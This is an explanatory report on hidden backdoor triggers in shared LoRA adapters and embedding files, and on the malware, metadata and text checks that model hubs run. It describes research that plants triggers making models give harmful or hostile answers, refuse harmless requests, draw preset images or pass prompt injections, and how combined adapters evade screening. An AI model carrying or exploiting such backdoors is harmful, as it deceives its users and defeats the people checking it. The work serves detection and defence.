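# Detecting hidden triggers in shared model adapters and embedding files

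## What adapters and embedding files are, and how a trigger can hide in one

Adapters and embedding files are small files that customise a large AI model, called the base model, which its developer has published for anyone to download. The base model may write text, as Llama and Qwen do, or draw pictures from a written description, as Stable Diffusion does. An adapter adjusts the numbers inside the base model so that the model performs a particular task or draws in a particular style. An embedding file teaches an image model a new word without changing those numbers. People upload and download both kinds of file on sites called model hubs, such as Hugging Face and Civitai.

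*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of language-model adapters, and that users often deploy them after no more than a quick sanity check. For image models, *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 Hugging Face examination of 10,000 shared models, more than 70% of which used LoRA, the most common adapter format. Most of these files come from strangers. A stranger can train a file to work as described but behave differently when a certain word or phrase appears in the input.

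### Tokens and embeddings

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its index number in a fixed dictionary. Common words are usually single tokens. A string that isn't in the dictionary is split into several tokens. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "[V]", which becomes "[", "V" and "]". The model then looks up each index in a table to get the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) fixed by the developer's training run, and does all its later computation on vectors.

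Any string, even a meaningless one, therefore has a token sequence and can in principle serve as a trigger. A small file can alter the model either by adding a row to the lookup table, as an embedding file does, or by changing the arithmetic that follows, as an adapter does.

### LoRA adapters

Most of a model's numbers, its weights, sit in large matrices that multiply the vectors passing through. Retraining all of them for each new task produces a file as large as the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), proposed to freeze the original matrix W₀ and store only a change to it, as the product of two thin matrices:

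ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. For an input vector x, the original layer outputs W₀x, and the layer with the adapter outputs W₀x + BAx, leaving aside a constant that scales the second term. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Training adjusts only A and B.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, so the file stores 131,072 numbers for that matrix, 1/128 as many. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, and adapted only two kinds of matrix. This cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

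The same formula shows how a trigger can hide. In the simplest case, r = 1, A is a single row a, B is a single column b, and the adapter adds b × (a·x) to the layer's output. The product a·x measures how far the input vector points in the direction of a. If a is close to the vector of some unusual token, a·x is large when that token is present, and the adapter adds a large multiple of b. For most other text, a·x is small and the adapter adds almost nothing. Liu and Zhang derive a version of this from the training process. Every training prompt that contains the trigger pushes ΔW in the direction of the trigger's vector. These pushes add up, while variation from the surrounding words tends not to. Their argument assumes that context changes the trigger's vector only moderately. Real adapters also have more than one direction per matrix and change many layers at once, so the separation is seldom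 this clean, but a rank-16 adapter has more than enough capacity for both an advertised skill and a hidden one.

### Embedding files

Textual Inversion, the usual way of making an embedding file, works on the lookup table. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, began with three to five pictures of one thing, such as a particular cat, and a placeholder word, written S\*, that stood for it. They froze the image model completely and searched for a single vector v\* for the placeholder, such that prompts like "A photo of S\*" would lead the model to recreate the pictures. Image models of this type learn by guessing the noise in a noisy picture, so the search looks for the vector that makes the guess best on average:

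v\* = arg min over v of E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_θ(y))‖²

Here z_t is a compressed picture plus noise ε, t is the noise step, ε_θ is the model's estimate of the noise, and c_θ(y) is the encoded prompt. The vector v enters the formula only through the encoded prompt. Gal and colleagues ran this search for 5,000 steps on two graphics processors and produced one new pseudo-word that users could put into any sentence.

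In Stable Diffusion 1.x, a token's vector has 768 numbers, or about 3 KB at four bytes each. That fits the "few KBs" in Hugging Face's *Textual Inversion* documentation. *THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger figure of around 30 KB for version 1.5, compared with more than 5 GB for a model retrained with DreamBooth, which changes the image model itself. Part of the difference between 3 KB and 30 KB may come from files that hold several vectors for one word. The training guide *textual inversion*, for instance, sets four.

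A trigger hidden in an embedding file can do less than one hidden in an adapter. The base model is unchanged, so the new vector can only call up images the model could already produce. Huang and colleagues also point out that the vector has no effect on a prompt that doesn't contain its word, whereas an adapter takes part in processing every prompt. But the trigger can require more than that word. Wu and colleagues trained embeddings that behave normally in most sentences but produce an unrelated, preset image when the prompt also contains a chosen ordinary word. They wanted to stop people from making defamatory pictures of a concept, but the technique would work equally well for an attacker.

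### Activation words, hidden triggers and payloads

An embedding file has an effect only when the user types its word, and many adapters also come with a word that brings out the advertised style or character. People often call this activation word a "trigger word", but makers publish it in the description. A hidden trigger is an input that the description does not mention and that switches on behaviour the description does not mention either. The learned link between the trigger and this behaviour is a backdoor, and the behaviour is the payload. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a very simple example, an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears. According to *LoRAScan* (2026), realistic payloads include harmful content, malicious code, political propaganda and covert advertising.

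A hidden trigger can work in exactly the same way as an activation word, except that it isn't disclosed. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors with the ordinary personalisation procedure, changing only the pictures, so that images of a backpack were paired with the caption "[V] dog". A checker who finds that a file reacts strongly to an odd string may therefore have found only the activation word. To tell which it is, the checker has to compare the file's behaviour with its stated purpose.

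Microsoft describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, to carry out the attacker's chosen activity when the trigger phrase appears. This differs from the usual malware in a model file, which is code that runs when a computer loads the file. Conventional scanners look for that code, but a backdoor consists only of weights with slightly different values from those in a clean file.

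An experiment by Lelle shows why testing a shared file on its advertised task fails to reveal a hidden trigger. He trained adapters that turn a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a security filter that labels each prompt as benign or as an "injection", meaning text that tries to override an application's instructions. He added 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean training examples. Each poisoned example was an injection with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front and the label "benign". He then tested the poisoned adapter and one trained without poison on 116 new prompts, 60 of them injections.

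| | No poisoned examples | 25 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test prompts | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Injections caught, without the phrase | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Injections labelled benign, with the phrase | 1.7% | 100% |

These figures come from a single training run at each setting, and the exact match between the first two rows is partly luck. Lelle's other poisoned adapters scored a little higher or lower on ordinary prompts, with no drop that would make a user suspicious. The accuracy test missed the trigger because it measures behaviour only on the prompts in the test set, and none of them contained the phrase. A larger test set of the same kind would not help. Any attacker who knew the phrase could still get every injection past the filter.

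### What a checker has to work with

Lelle describes the checker's position much as most of the research does. The checker has the adapter file, the base model and the stated purpose, and can run the adapter and model together on any input. The checker does not have the training data, and does not know the trigger, the payload, or anything about the maker beyond what the hub displays. The maker controls the training data and procedure, writes the description, and can test the file against any public check before uploading it. On these assumptions, the maker cannot alter the base model, whose published copies anyone can verify, or insert text into a particular user's prompts. A hidden trigger is therefore useful only if it reaches the model some other way. The attacker sends it in the security-filter case, and an unsuspecting user might type it in others.

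That leaves four things to examine. One is the text in and around the file, including the description, the activation word, and the settings that the training software records, such as the rank. Reading it takes little effort, but the maker can write anything there. Another is the model's output on chosen phrases. The checker compiles a list of candidate phrases, called a probe set, runs the adapter on each, and looks for replies that do not fit the stated purpose.

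A checker can't see the training data but may be able to recover some of it from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that poisoned language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so a checker can sometimes get the model to reproduce them and work back to the trigger. Finally, the detector presented in *PEFTGuard* (2024) judges a file from the adapter's weights alone, without using prompts or running the model.

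Studies that agree on this outline still differ in which example files they assume the checker has. Liu and Zhang assume 200 image adapters known to be clean and no poisoned ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues never run the model, but for each base model they first fit their detector to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, so its training data includes examples of the attacks it will face. A hub could collect clean files fairly easily, but it would have to make most of the poisoned ones itself and could only guess at what real attackers do.

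Other defences work while the model is in use. *LoRAScan*, for example, rejects prompts that cause abnormal spikes inside an adapter. This can protect someone who has already installed a file, but a hub deciding whether to distribute the file has no triggered prompt to examine.

### Measuring attacks and checks

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. In Lelle's experiment, the triggered inputs were the 60 injections with the phrase in front. The poisoned adapter let all 60 through (100%), and the clean adapter let one through (1.7%). Because even a clean adapter makes mistakes, the attack success rate means little without the clean adapter's rate for comparison.

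Other measures describe how well a check works. Suppose a check gives each file a suspicion score. Four clean files score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four poisoned files score 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the check flags every file above 0.5, it wrongly flags one of the four clean files, a false positive rate of 25%, and catches three of the four poisoned files, a detection rate of 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive and still catches the same three poisoned files. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all four poisoned files but wrongly flags the one clean file again.

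AUC is the area under the curve that plots these two rates against each other, and it summarizes a check's performance without depending on a particular threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned file scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs, and the poisoned file scores higher in 15 of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. A perfect check has an AUC of 1.0, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

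A check with a high AUC can still flag far more clean files than poisoned ones. On 840 poisoned and 840 clean image adapters, Liu and Zhang report an AUC of 0.96, a detection rate of 96.55% and a false positive rate of 10.95%. The false positive rate largely reflects their choice of threshold, which about a tenth of their clean reference files exceeded. A stricter threshold cut false positives to 5.24% but lowered detection to 84.29%. Half of their test files were poisoned, and the share on a real hub is presumably far smaller. If it were one in a thousand, a hub that screened 10,000 adapters at the first threshold would flag about 1,100 files, of which only about ten would be poisoned. Someone would then have to examine all 1,100 by other means.

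A small test set gives only a rough estimate of a check's false positive rate. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report a rate of zero for each of three base models, using 50 clean test adapters per model. But a check with a true false positive rate of 6% would still flag none of 50 clean adapters about one time in twenty. On a hub with hundreds of thousands of adapters, a 6% rate would mean thousands of clean adapters wrongly flagged.

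## Experiments that planted triggers in embeddings and adapters

How much a hidden trigger disturbs the rest of a model depends on where its maker puts it. In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared two places, in what they believed to be the first study of backdoors planted through personalisation methods. What they call a "nouveau-token" backdoor uses Textual Inversion to add the trigger to the model's dictionary as a new entry with its own vector, without changing the rest of the model. Their "legacy-token" backdoor uses tokens already in the dictionary as the trigger, and training with DreamBooth changes how the image generator responds to them.

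### New tokens and existing tokens

A new token can consist of common words. Huang and colleagues registered the phrase "beautiful car" as a single new token and trained it on pictures of a Chow Chow dog. The prompt "a photo of a beautiful car on a road" then produced the dog, while "beautiful" and "car" kept their usual meanings when used separately. The phrase counts as a new token because the tokeniser looks up the pair as one unit. A bare "[V]" trained on pictures of a can was easier to notice. The prompt "[V] car" produced cars with the texture of the can, which might make a user suspicious.

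The team paired two triggers, "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", with five payload objects, such as a backpack and a clock. They generated 100 images for each pairing and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to decide whether each image showed the payload. With new tokens, the success rate was 99% to 100% in all ten pairings. With existing tokens, it ranged from 44% to 100% and averaged 87%. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the meanings existing words already have. The model has learned that "car" means a car, so "[V] car" stands for both a car and a backpack, and the model sometimes draws one and sometimes the other.

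Here the study used CLIP to check only the general category, so any backpack counted as a success. The figures therefore do not measure whether an attacker can make the model draw one particular object or person, which the study also claims.

Huang and colleagues also write that a few pictures, or even one, can be enough. In their experiment on this point, they always used six training pictures and varied how many showed the payload, a dog. The rest showed what the caption described.

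| Dog pictures out of six | New token, "[V] car" | New token, "[V] fridge" | Existing tokens, "[V] car" | Existing tokens, "[V] fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 75% | 49% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 73% | 77% | 3% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

One dog picture among six had almost no effect. Training on a single picture without conflicting ones might work better, but this experiment doesn't support the one-picture claim. It shows that six pictures are enough, and the other experiments used four to six.

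The two kinds of poisoned model differed most on prompts without the trigger. Huang and colleagues prompted ten models of each kind for ordinary objects such as a bowl, a dog or a fridge. The clean model drew the right object 94% to 100% of the time, and the models with a new token did equally well. The DreamBooth models drew the right object 6% of the time for fridges and 54% for cans and dogs, their best categories. A checker could therefore notice a problem with a DreamBooth model by prompting it for a fridge.

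Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker publishes a whole model, and they doubted that a victim could find a new token among tens of thousands of dictionary entries. New tokens are much easier to find in a separate embedding file, because the file lists them. A checker can try each one in a prompt and look at the result, and an entry named "beautiful car" would look odd even without this test.

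### How much a few vectors can hold

Wu and colleagues used Themis to make protective embeddings that react only when a second, ordinary word appears elsewhere in the prompt, so typing the file's own word alone would not expose them. One of these embeddings lets a user place the Eiffel Tower in any harmless scene, but adding "on fire" to the prompt produces a red teapot.

The team tested two image models, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1, in four scenarios: deception, sexual material, illegal activity and shocking content. They asked 100 people whether each image matched its prompt, and counted the protection as successful when the image did not. The success rate was 95% to 100% with the team's embeddings and 2% to 47% with ordinary ones. The 47% shows that an ordinary embedding often fails to combine with a sensitive word even without the protection.

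Unlike an attack success rate, this measure counts any image without the forbidden scene as a success, even if no teapot appears. Still, the preset picture usually seems to have appeared. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the triggered images scored 0.68 to 0.75 against the preset picture, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for ordinary embeddings. Normal quality suffered little, with similarity to the advertised object falling in six of the eight comparisons, at worst from 0.85 to 0.80.

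A vector for Latent Diffusion has only 1,280 numbers, but it probably doesn't have to store a list of forbidden words and a picture for each. The base model's text encoder already mixes each token's vector with those of its neighbours, so the same vector has a different effect beside "fire" than beside "snow". Training only has to find a vector that produces something close to a teapot when combined with "fire" and combines normally with most other words.

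This would also explain why the triggers spread to related words. An embedding trained on "on fire" reacted to "fire" alone 99.5% of the time, and moving the phrase around the prompt made almost no difference. Misspellings such as "fyre" worked 89% to 95% of the time. Synonyms left out of training also worked, and those closest in meaning worked best. A checker could therefore find such a trigger without guessing the exact word. But Wu and colleagues wanted broad triggers and varied the training prompts to get them. An attacker would probably want a narrow one, and their experiments do not show how narrow a trigger in an embedding can be.

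To test how many groups of synonyms one embedding could hold, the researchers put several into it and gave each group its own preset picture. With three groups, for burning, rebellion and catastrophe, protection succeeded 96%, 94% and 100% of the time. However, the preset pictures began to blend, and an alarm clock and an elephant statue came out shaped like teapots. The largest test used eight groups of 8 to 15 synonyms, for a total of 64 to 120 trigger words, in one to three vectors. Protection stayed at roughly 94% or higher. The advertised object became less accurate as the number of groups grew, but adding vectors restored some of the accuracy.

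Three of these vectors hold 3,840 numbers, about 15 KB at four bytes each. A file of that size can react to around a hundred words, but only crudely, which is enough for protection because any wrong picture will do. An attacker who needs a recognisable payload, such as a particular politician's face, would be able to fit far fewer words. Packing in many words also makes the triggers easier to detect, since Wu and colleagues found that their embeddings sometimes blocked prompts they should have allowed. A checker can't detect triggers from file size, because a clean embedding with the same number of vectors is exactly as large.

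The triggers also worked on modified copies of the same Stable Diffusion version, which many users run. On two such copies, protection succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. A hub that finds a trigger on the standard model can therefore expect it to work for many users of modified ones. An embedding made for version 1.5 would not fit version 2.1, however, because the two versions use vectors of different lengths.

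### Image adapters that keep their quality

An attacker can avoid the damage that DreamBooth did to ordinary images by training an adapter instead. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (*When LoRA Betrays*, 2026) made LoRA adapters that cause the model to draw a car for the prompt "a photo of a car" but a cat, a dog or a plane for "a photo of a cool car". For each payload, they generated 5,000 ordinary and 5,000 triggered images, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the triggered ones. Their method, MasqLoRA, had an attack success rate of 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

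The poisoned adapter only slightly reduced the quality of ordinary images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, their CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, was 31.4, compared with 32.4 for a clean adapter. On Stable Diffusion XL, the scores were 32.0 and 32.6. Few users would notice differences this small, and a checker who has only the poisoned adapter has no clean version to compare it with.

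An adapter trained simply on the same mixture of clean and poisoned pictures produced the payload only about 5% of the time on either model. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to "car" and "cool car" having almost the same encoding. A low-rank change tends to treat similar inputs alike, so the clean and poisoned pictures push the same few adapter weights in opposite directions. Their method avoids this conflict by making the text encoder treat the trigger as another name for the payload. By the same reasoning, a rare token sequence far from the advertised word should be easier to plant, but all their triggers consisted of common words.

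In the base model, "car" and "cool car" have similar encodings, and a clean adapter keeps them similar. When Lyu and colleagues loaded an adapter with a backdoor that made "cool car" mean "cat", the similarity dropped sharply at the word "cool". They suggest checking for such drops among common words near an adapter's subject, because they expect attackers to prefer common words to obscure symbols. A checker who tests only common words would miss a trigger that uses an obscure symbol.

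File size is a weaker clue. The backdoored adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 28 million parameters and the clean one had 11 million, which is 56 MB and 22 MB at two bytes each. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) give 2 MB to 200 MB as the common range for image adapters in *Customization under Fire*, so neither file would stand out.

Backdoors in adapters for artistic styles were less reliable. Lyu and colleagues tested six styles with six kinds of disturbing content, such as gore and self-harm, and used the phrase "high-quality" as the trigger. The payload appeared 75% to 88% of the time. They judged that the styles had not suffered noticeably, but they report no scores for clean style adapters to confirm this. Many people type "high-quality" out of habit, so a backdoor with this trigger would catch many victims but probably not stay hidden for long.

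Users often load several adapters at once. When Lyu and colleagues loaded four backdoored object adapters together, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6%. With four style adapters, it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. Ordinary images got worse too, with CLIP scores falling from 31.2 to 27.3 for objects and from 30.6 to 23.4 for styles. Every adapter in these stacks had a backdoor, so the test does not show how one poisoned adapter behaves among three clean ones, which users are more likely to encounter.

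Lyu and colleagues also re-ran the attack by Huang and colleagues and measured a success rate of 82.5%, well below the 99.3% originally reported for new tokens. Lyu and colleagues do not specify which of the two token types they tested, and their prompts and classifier differed from those in the original study. Success rates from different studies are at best roughly comparable.

### Language-model adapters and combined backdoors

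An attacker can also combine adapters before uploading them. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained language-model adapters that contained only a backdoor, then added their weights to existing adapters for useful skills, with no further training. An attacker could therefore add one backdoor to many popular adapters with little effort. Liu and colleagues argue that few people would try a complete language model from an unknown maker, but many will try a small adapter that promises better results on their task.

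Their payloads were harmful answers that the base model normally refuses to give, hostile replies, and refusals of harmless requests. They took the triggers from an existing collection of backdoor tests. The table gives results for the combining method they recommend, averaged over adapters that change different sets of matrices.

| Base model | Advertised skill | Score, clean adapter | Score, combined adapter | Attack success rate |
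|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Commonsense reasoning | 87.5 | 84.7 | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical questions | 65.0 | 62.5 | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Programming | 43.7 | 34.0 | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Commonsense reasoning | 86.2 | 85.7 | 72.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Medical questions | 60.0 | 57.5 | 99.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Programming | 34.3 | 26.3 | 99.4% |

The reasoning and medical adapters kept almost all of their performance. The programming adapters lost more than a fifth of theirs, which a checker could notice by also testing the original adapter. Someone with only the combined file might still be satisfied, because the poisoned file scored far higher on commonsense reasoning than the 70.4 that Llama 3.1 scored without any adapter. The main results omit attack success rates for the clean adapters, so it is unclear how often those adapters would have given a harmful or hostile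 answer anyway.

Combining adapters can weaken a backdoor. When Liu and colleagues added together two adapters that changed the same matrices in Llama 3.1, the backdoor worked only 55% of the time on average in the reasoning test. When they instead trained a finished reasoning adapter further on the backdoor examples, the backdoor worked almost every time. But the reasoning score fell from 87.5 to 41.3, so the accuracy test that most users run would have exposed the file. On Mistral, the same procedure left the score almost unchanged, at 85.5. An attacker would therefore have to test each base model separately, as would a checker who wanted to rely on lost quality as a warning.

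The backdoor was mostly in the adapter's changes to the feed-forward matrices. Each layer of a language model has these matrices, which process each position separately, and attention matrices, which combine information from different words. In one backdoor-only adapter, removing the feed-forward changes cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, while removing any one of the attention changes had no effect. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the same work, found a weaker form of this pattern in the older Llama 2. A backdoored mathematics adapter mentioned Amazon in 92.5% of its answers to questions about OpenAI. Removing the feed-forward changes cut this to 35%, and the adapter was then as good at mathematics as a clean one. The result suggests that weight inspection might start with the feed-forward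 changes, but a hub could not simply delete them from every upload because many honest adapters use them.

Combining adapters can also leave a mark in the settings file, which lists the matrices an adapter changes. Liu and colleagues found that 1,299 of 1,836 LoRA adapters for one Llama 2 model changed only the query and value attention matrices. If an attacker adds a feed-forward backdoor to one of these adapters, the result has a layout that typically fewer than ten honest adapters share, and a hub could flag it without running anything. The combined file may also contain matrices copied from an adapter already on the hub, which a comparison of uploads might reveal. Liu and colleagues also designed combinations with a common layout, and Chen and colleagues report that poisoned image adapters passed the screening at two hubs. These claims of evasion hold only for the checks that each team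 tried.

### How often such files occur

In all of these experiments, the researchers made the poisoned files themselves, so the attack success rates do not measure how many files on a hub are poisoned or how often users type the triggers. Liu and colleagues assume that users will download the file and enter the trigger phrase, and their experiments test neither assumption.

In May 2025, Liu and colleagues found 4,543 adapters on Hugging Face for four popular language models, 4,311 of them LoRA adapters. A search for "LoRA" across the whole site returned more than 36,000 results. Civitai trained 868,069 LoRA adapters a month, according to a case study by the cloud company Runpod that Chen and colleagues cite. These totals show how many files a hub might have to check, but the counts did not involve searching the files for backdoors, so they don't show whether poisoned files are common.

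Estimating the share of poisoned files would require examining a random sample of real uploads. If a perfect check found nothing in 3,000 files, the true share would probably be below one in a thousand, which could still mean up to 300 poisoned files on a hub with 300,000 adapters. An imperfect check would leave more uncertainty. Measuring how many real backdoors it misses requires already knowing which files contain them, so researchers can only measure this on backdoors they planted. Real attackers may make different choices, such as using the plain training that failed for "cool car" or a rare token sequence that no one would type by accident.

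## What model hubs check today, and what text checks can find

Hugging Face and Civitai both scan uploaded files for malicious code. Both also have rules about what people may share, and these mostly concern what a model openly does. Neither hub's documentation of these checks mentions a test for hidden triggers.

### Malware scans and file formats

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation, the hub scans every file with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time the owner changes the repository, the folder that holds a model and its description. If ClamAV finds a problem, the hub warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. Cisco has agreed to provide an updated version of ClamAV for these scans. Carreira and Quintero announced a further check of more than 2.2 million public repositories against VirusTotal's malware database in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal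 collaborate to strengthen AI security*.

A separate scan checks files in pickle, the default format for models made with the PyTorch software. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and these instructions can import a function and run it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* guide includes an example file that should only return a sentence when loaded, but first prints a message its maker inserted. An attacker could instead add a command that steals passwords. The hub's scanner reads the instructions without running them, lists what they import, and highlights anything suspicious. Hugging Face warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user.

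The hub also shows results from outside scanners, including one from the security company JFrog and Protect AI's Guardian. Hugging Face says on its *Third-party scanner* page that code inside a model file is often harmless, so JFrog's scanner analyses the code before raising an alarm. Guardian looks for pickle, Keras and other exploits. Even so, Trail of Bits argued in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that people who download models have "little to no protection" against malicious files. Trail of Bits was promoting its own scanner, but Hugging Face also concedes in its disclaimer that malicious files can get through.

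Civitai runs similar checks. Its *Model versions* documentation lists a pickle scan result and a virus scan result for each file, and Civitai's *ModelClamScan* processing step runs ClamAV on a model. Arc en Ciel, a smaller hub, is stricter. According to its *Trust* page, it releases a file for normal download only if the scan result is clean, and it holds back formats that can contain pickle code.

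Many hub files now use safetensors, a format designed to avoid the problem. A safetensors file has a short header that gives the name, shape and number type of each matrix, followed by the numbers. The security company OPSWAT points out that the format has no mechanism for running code, so a program that loads the file just copies the numbers into memory.

Safetensors does not protect against a backdoor, because the backdoor consists only of weights. If Lelle saved his clean and poisoned security filters in this format, the two files would contain matrices with the same names and shapes but different numbers. An antivirus program can recognise byte patterns from known malware, but an attacker who retrains the same backdoor from a different random start gets different numbers, so a byte pattern from the old weights would not match the new ones.

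Microsoft recommends malware scanning as the first line of defence, but only against malicious code. Users may not make this distinction when they see a clean scan result. Hugging Face introduces JFrog's program as one that "detects malicious behavior in machine learning models", although the program analyses code.

Digital signatures have a similar limit. Hugging Face lets people sign their uploads, which shows that a file came from a particular person. This helps users who already trust that person, but a stranger can also sign a poisoned adapter.

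### Content rules and reports

Hugging Face's content policy bans all sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without the subject's consent, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks the policies of online platforms. ConductAtlas also reports that makers must take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before uploading anything. The policy also bans content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". An adapter with a hidden trigger for writing malicious code would probably break this rule, but Hugging Face could enforce it only after someone had found the trigger.

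Civitai went further on real people's likenesses in 2025, when it banned models designed to reproduce them. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* links the ban to new legislation and pressure from payment processors. Each entry in Civitai's *Models* documentation has fields called "minor" and "poi". "Poi" seems to mark models of real people, since Civitai uses the same abbreviation for its system that detects unauthorised likenesses.

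Civitai described its other checks in *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025). It scans prompts, model descriptions, comments and usernames, and it classifies the images that users generate or upload. It also works with Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to detect child sexual abuse material, and asks community members to rate images. The article gives no error rates for these checks. Most of them apply only to what people write or post on the site. If someone downloads an adapter and runs it at home, their prompts and images don't go through Civitai's filters. The preview pictures on a model's page do, but the maker chooses those pictures and can leave out anything a hidden trigger produces.

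Even openly harmful models get past hub rules. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found new copies on Hugging Face of models that Civitai had removed. A year later, AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven produced sexualised images of people without their consent, and the testers did not have to bypass any safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Moderators could have discovered these capabilities by reading descriptions or trying the tools. Those checks would be much less useful for finding a hidden trigger, because the description and the ordinary output can both be harmless.

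A hub could use file hashes to recognise and block a known poisoned adapter when someone uploads it again. A SHA-256 hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. 404 Media found the copies on Hugging Face through an archive that people could search by a model's name, old link or SHA-256 hash. Civitai also records these hashes and lets anyone look up as many as 10,000 at a time. Changing a single byte of a file changes its hash, so this method catches only exact copies. A hash of the weights alone would still match after edits to the header, but not after further training.

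Users can also report a model. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, they select a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or "other") and write a description, and the report opens a public discussion. If the community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists several possible responses, from showing the model less prominently to disabling access. Civitai can archive a model, which removes its download link, or take it down, which also removes its images. Neither measure affects copies people have already downloaded.

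Reports are unlikely to reveal many hidden triggers, because someone has to enter the trigger, notice the payload and suspect the adapter before reporting it. In Lelle's example, the attacker enters the trigger, and the security filter's owner sees only another prompt labelled benign. A public report can also alert the adapter's maker, who can then upload a new version with a different trigger.

### Where a trigger might be written down

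A hub can also search the text that comes with a file, which is much cheaper than running a model.

| Where to look | What it might reveal | Why it might reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Title, file name, tags and description | The advertised subject, or a word the maker forgot to remove | The maker writes all of it |
| Declared activation words | The words users should type | The list can be empty, and a hidden trigger would not be on it |
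| Metadata in the file's header | Training settings and, with some training programs, captions or counts of their tags | These notes are optional, and the maker can edit or delete them |
| Name of the new word in an embedding file | The word that calls up the learned vector | The maker can choose a harmless name |

Civitai's public records have separate fields for titles, descriptions, tags and file names. On Hugging Face, the description is called a model card. The record for each version of a Civitai model also has a list called "trainedWords", which a third-party programming library on pub.dev defines as "Words the model was trained on." The list is less complete than that definition suggests. It is empty in Civitai's own example, a full image model with more than 215,000 downloads. An empty list is therefore no reason for suspicion, and a filled-in list may still omit words that matter.

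The header can reveal more, because training software may fill it in without the maker thinking about it. Civitai's *ModelParseMetadata* step extracts the header of a safetensors file, but its documentation doesn't list which notes to expect, since they depend on the training program. Some programs record how often each tag appeared in the training images' captions.

Suppose a maker describes an adapter as drawing lighthouses and declares "lighthouse" as its only activation word. The tag counts in the file's header are 200 for "lighthouse" and 12 for "vq7 zrl". The maker trained the adapter on the second tag without declaring it, so a checker has good reason to try it in a prompt, though it might be a harmless leftover, such as a label used to sort pictures. Comparing the declared words with the tag counts can expose even a rare token sequence that no list of prohibited terms would contain,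 provided the maker left the counts in the file. A tag's strangeness is weaker evidence by itself, because makers often choose strange strings as activation words to avoid clashes with ordinary words.

An embedding file may store the name of its new word. Some programs use that name and others use the file name, so renaming a file can change what users have to type without changing the vector. A checker should therefore test the vector itself, whatever its name. Even a correct name may be only part of the trigger. The embeddings by Wu and colleagues also needed a phrase such as "on fire", which doesn't have to appear as text anywhere in the file.

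An attacker who knows about these checks can avoid all of them by deleting the notes and writing an innocent description. The adapter will work as before, because the model never uses this text when it runs. A hub could require complete metadata, but it could not easily confirm that the captions in a header were the ones the maker used.

### Matching text against a list

To search text automatically, a hub needs a list of prohibited terms and a rule for what counts as a match. Promptfoo's *Model Audit*, a command-line scanner, simply compares a model's name with a list of forbidden patterns. Civitai built a much larger system, which covered 18,000 concepts and variations at the start of 2025. Its filters were written as regular expressions, which are patterns that can match several spellings or combinations of words. Civitai later called this system "clever but brittle", because every new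 way around it took days of engineering work to address.

Suppose a hub bans pictures of blue giraffes, and the only term on its list is "blue giraffe". Exact matching searches for those characters in that order. Normalised matching first removes differences that don't affect the meaning. It might change capitals to lowercase, underscores to spaces, and digits used as letters back to letters, so "Blue_G1raffe" becomes "blue giraffe". Whoever writes the checker has to foresee each kind of disguise and add a rule for it.

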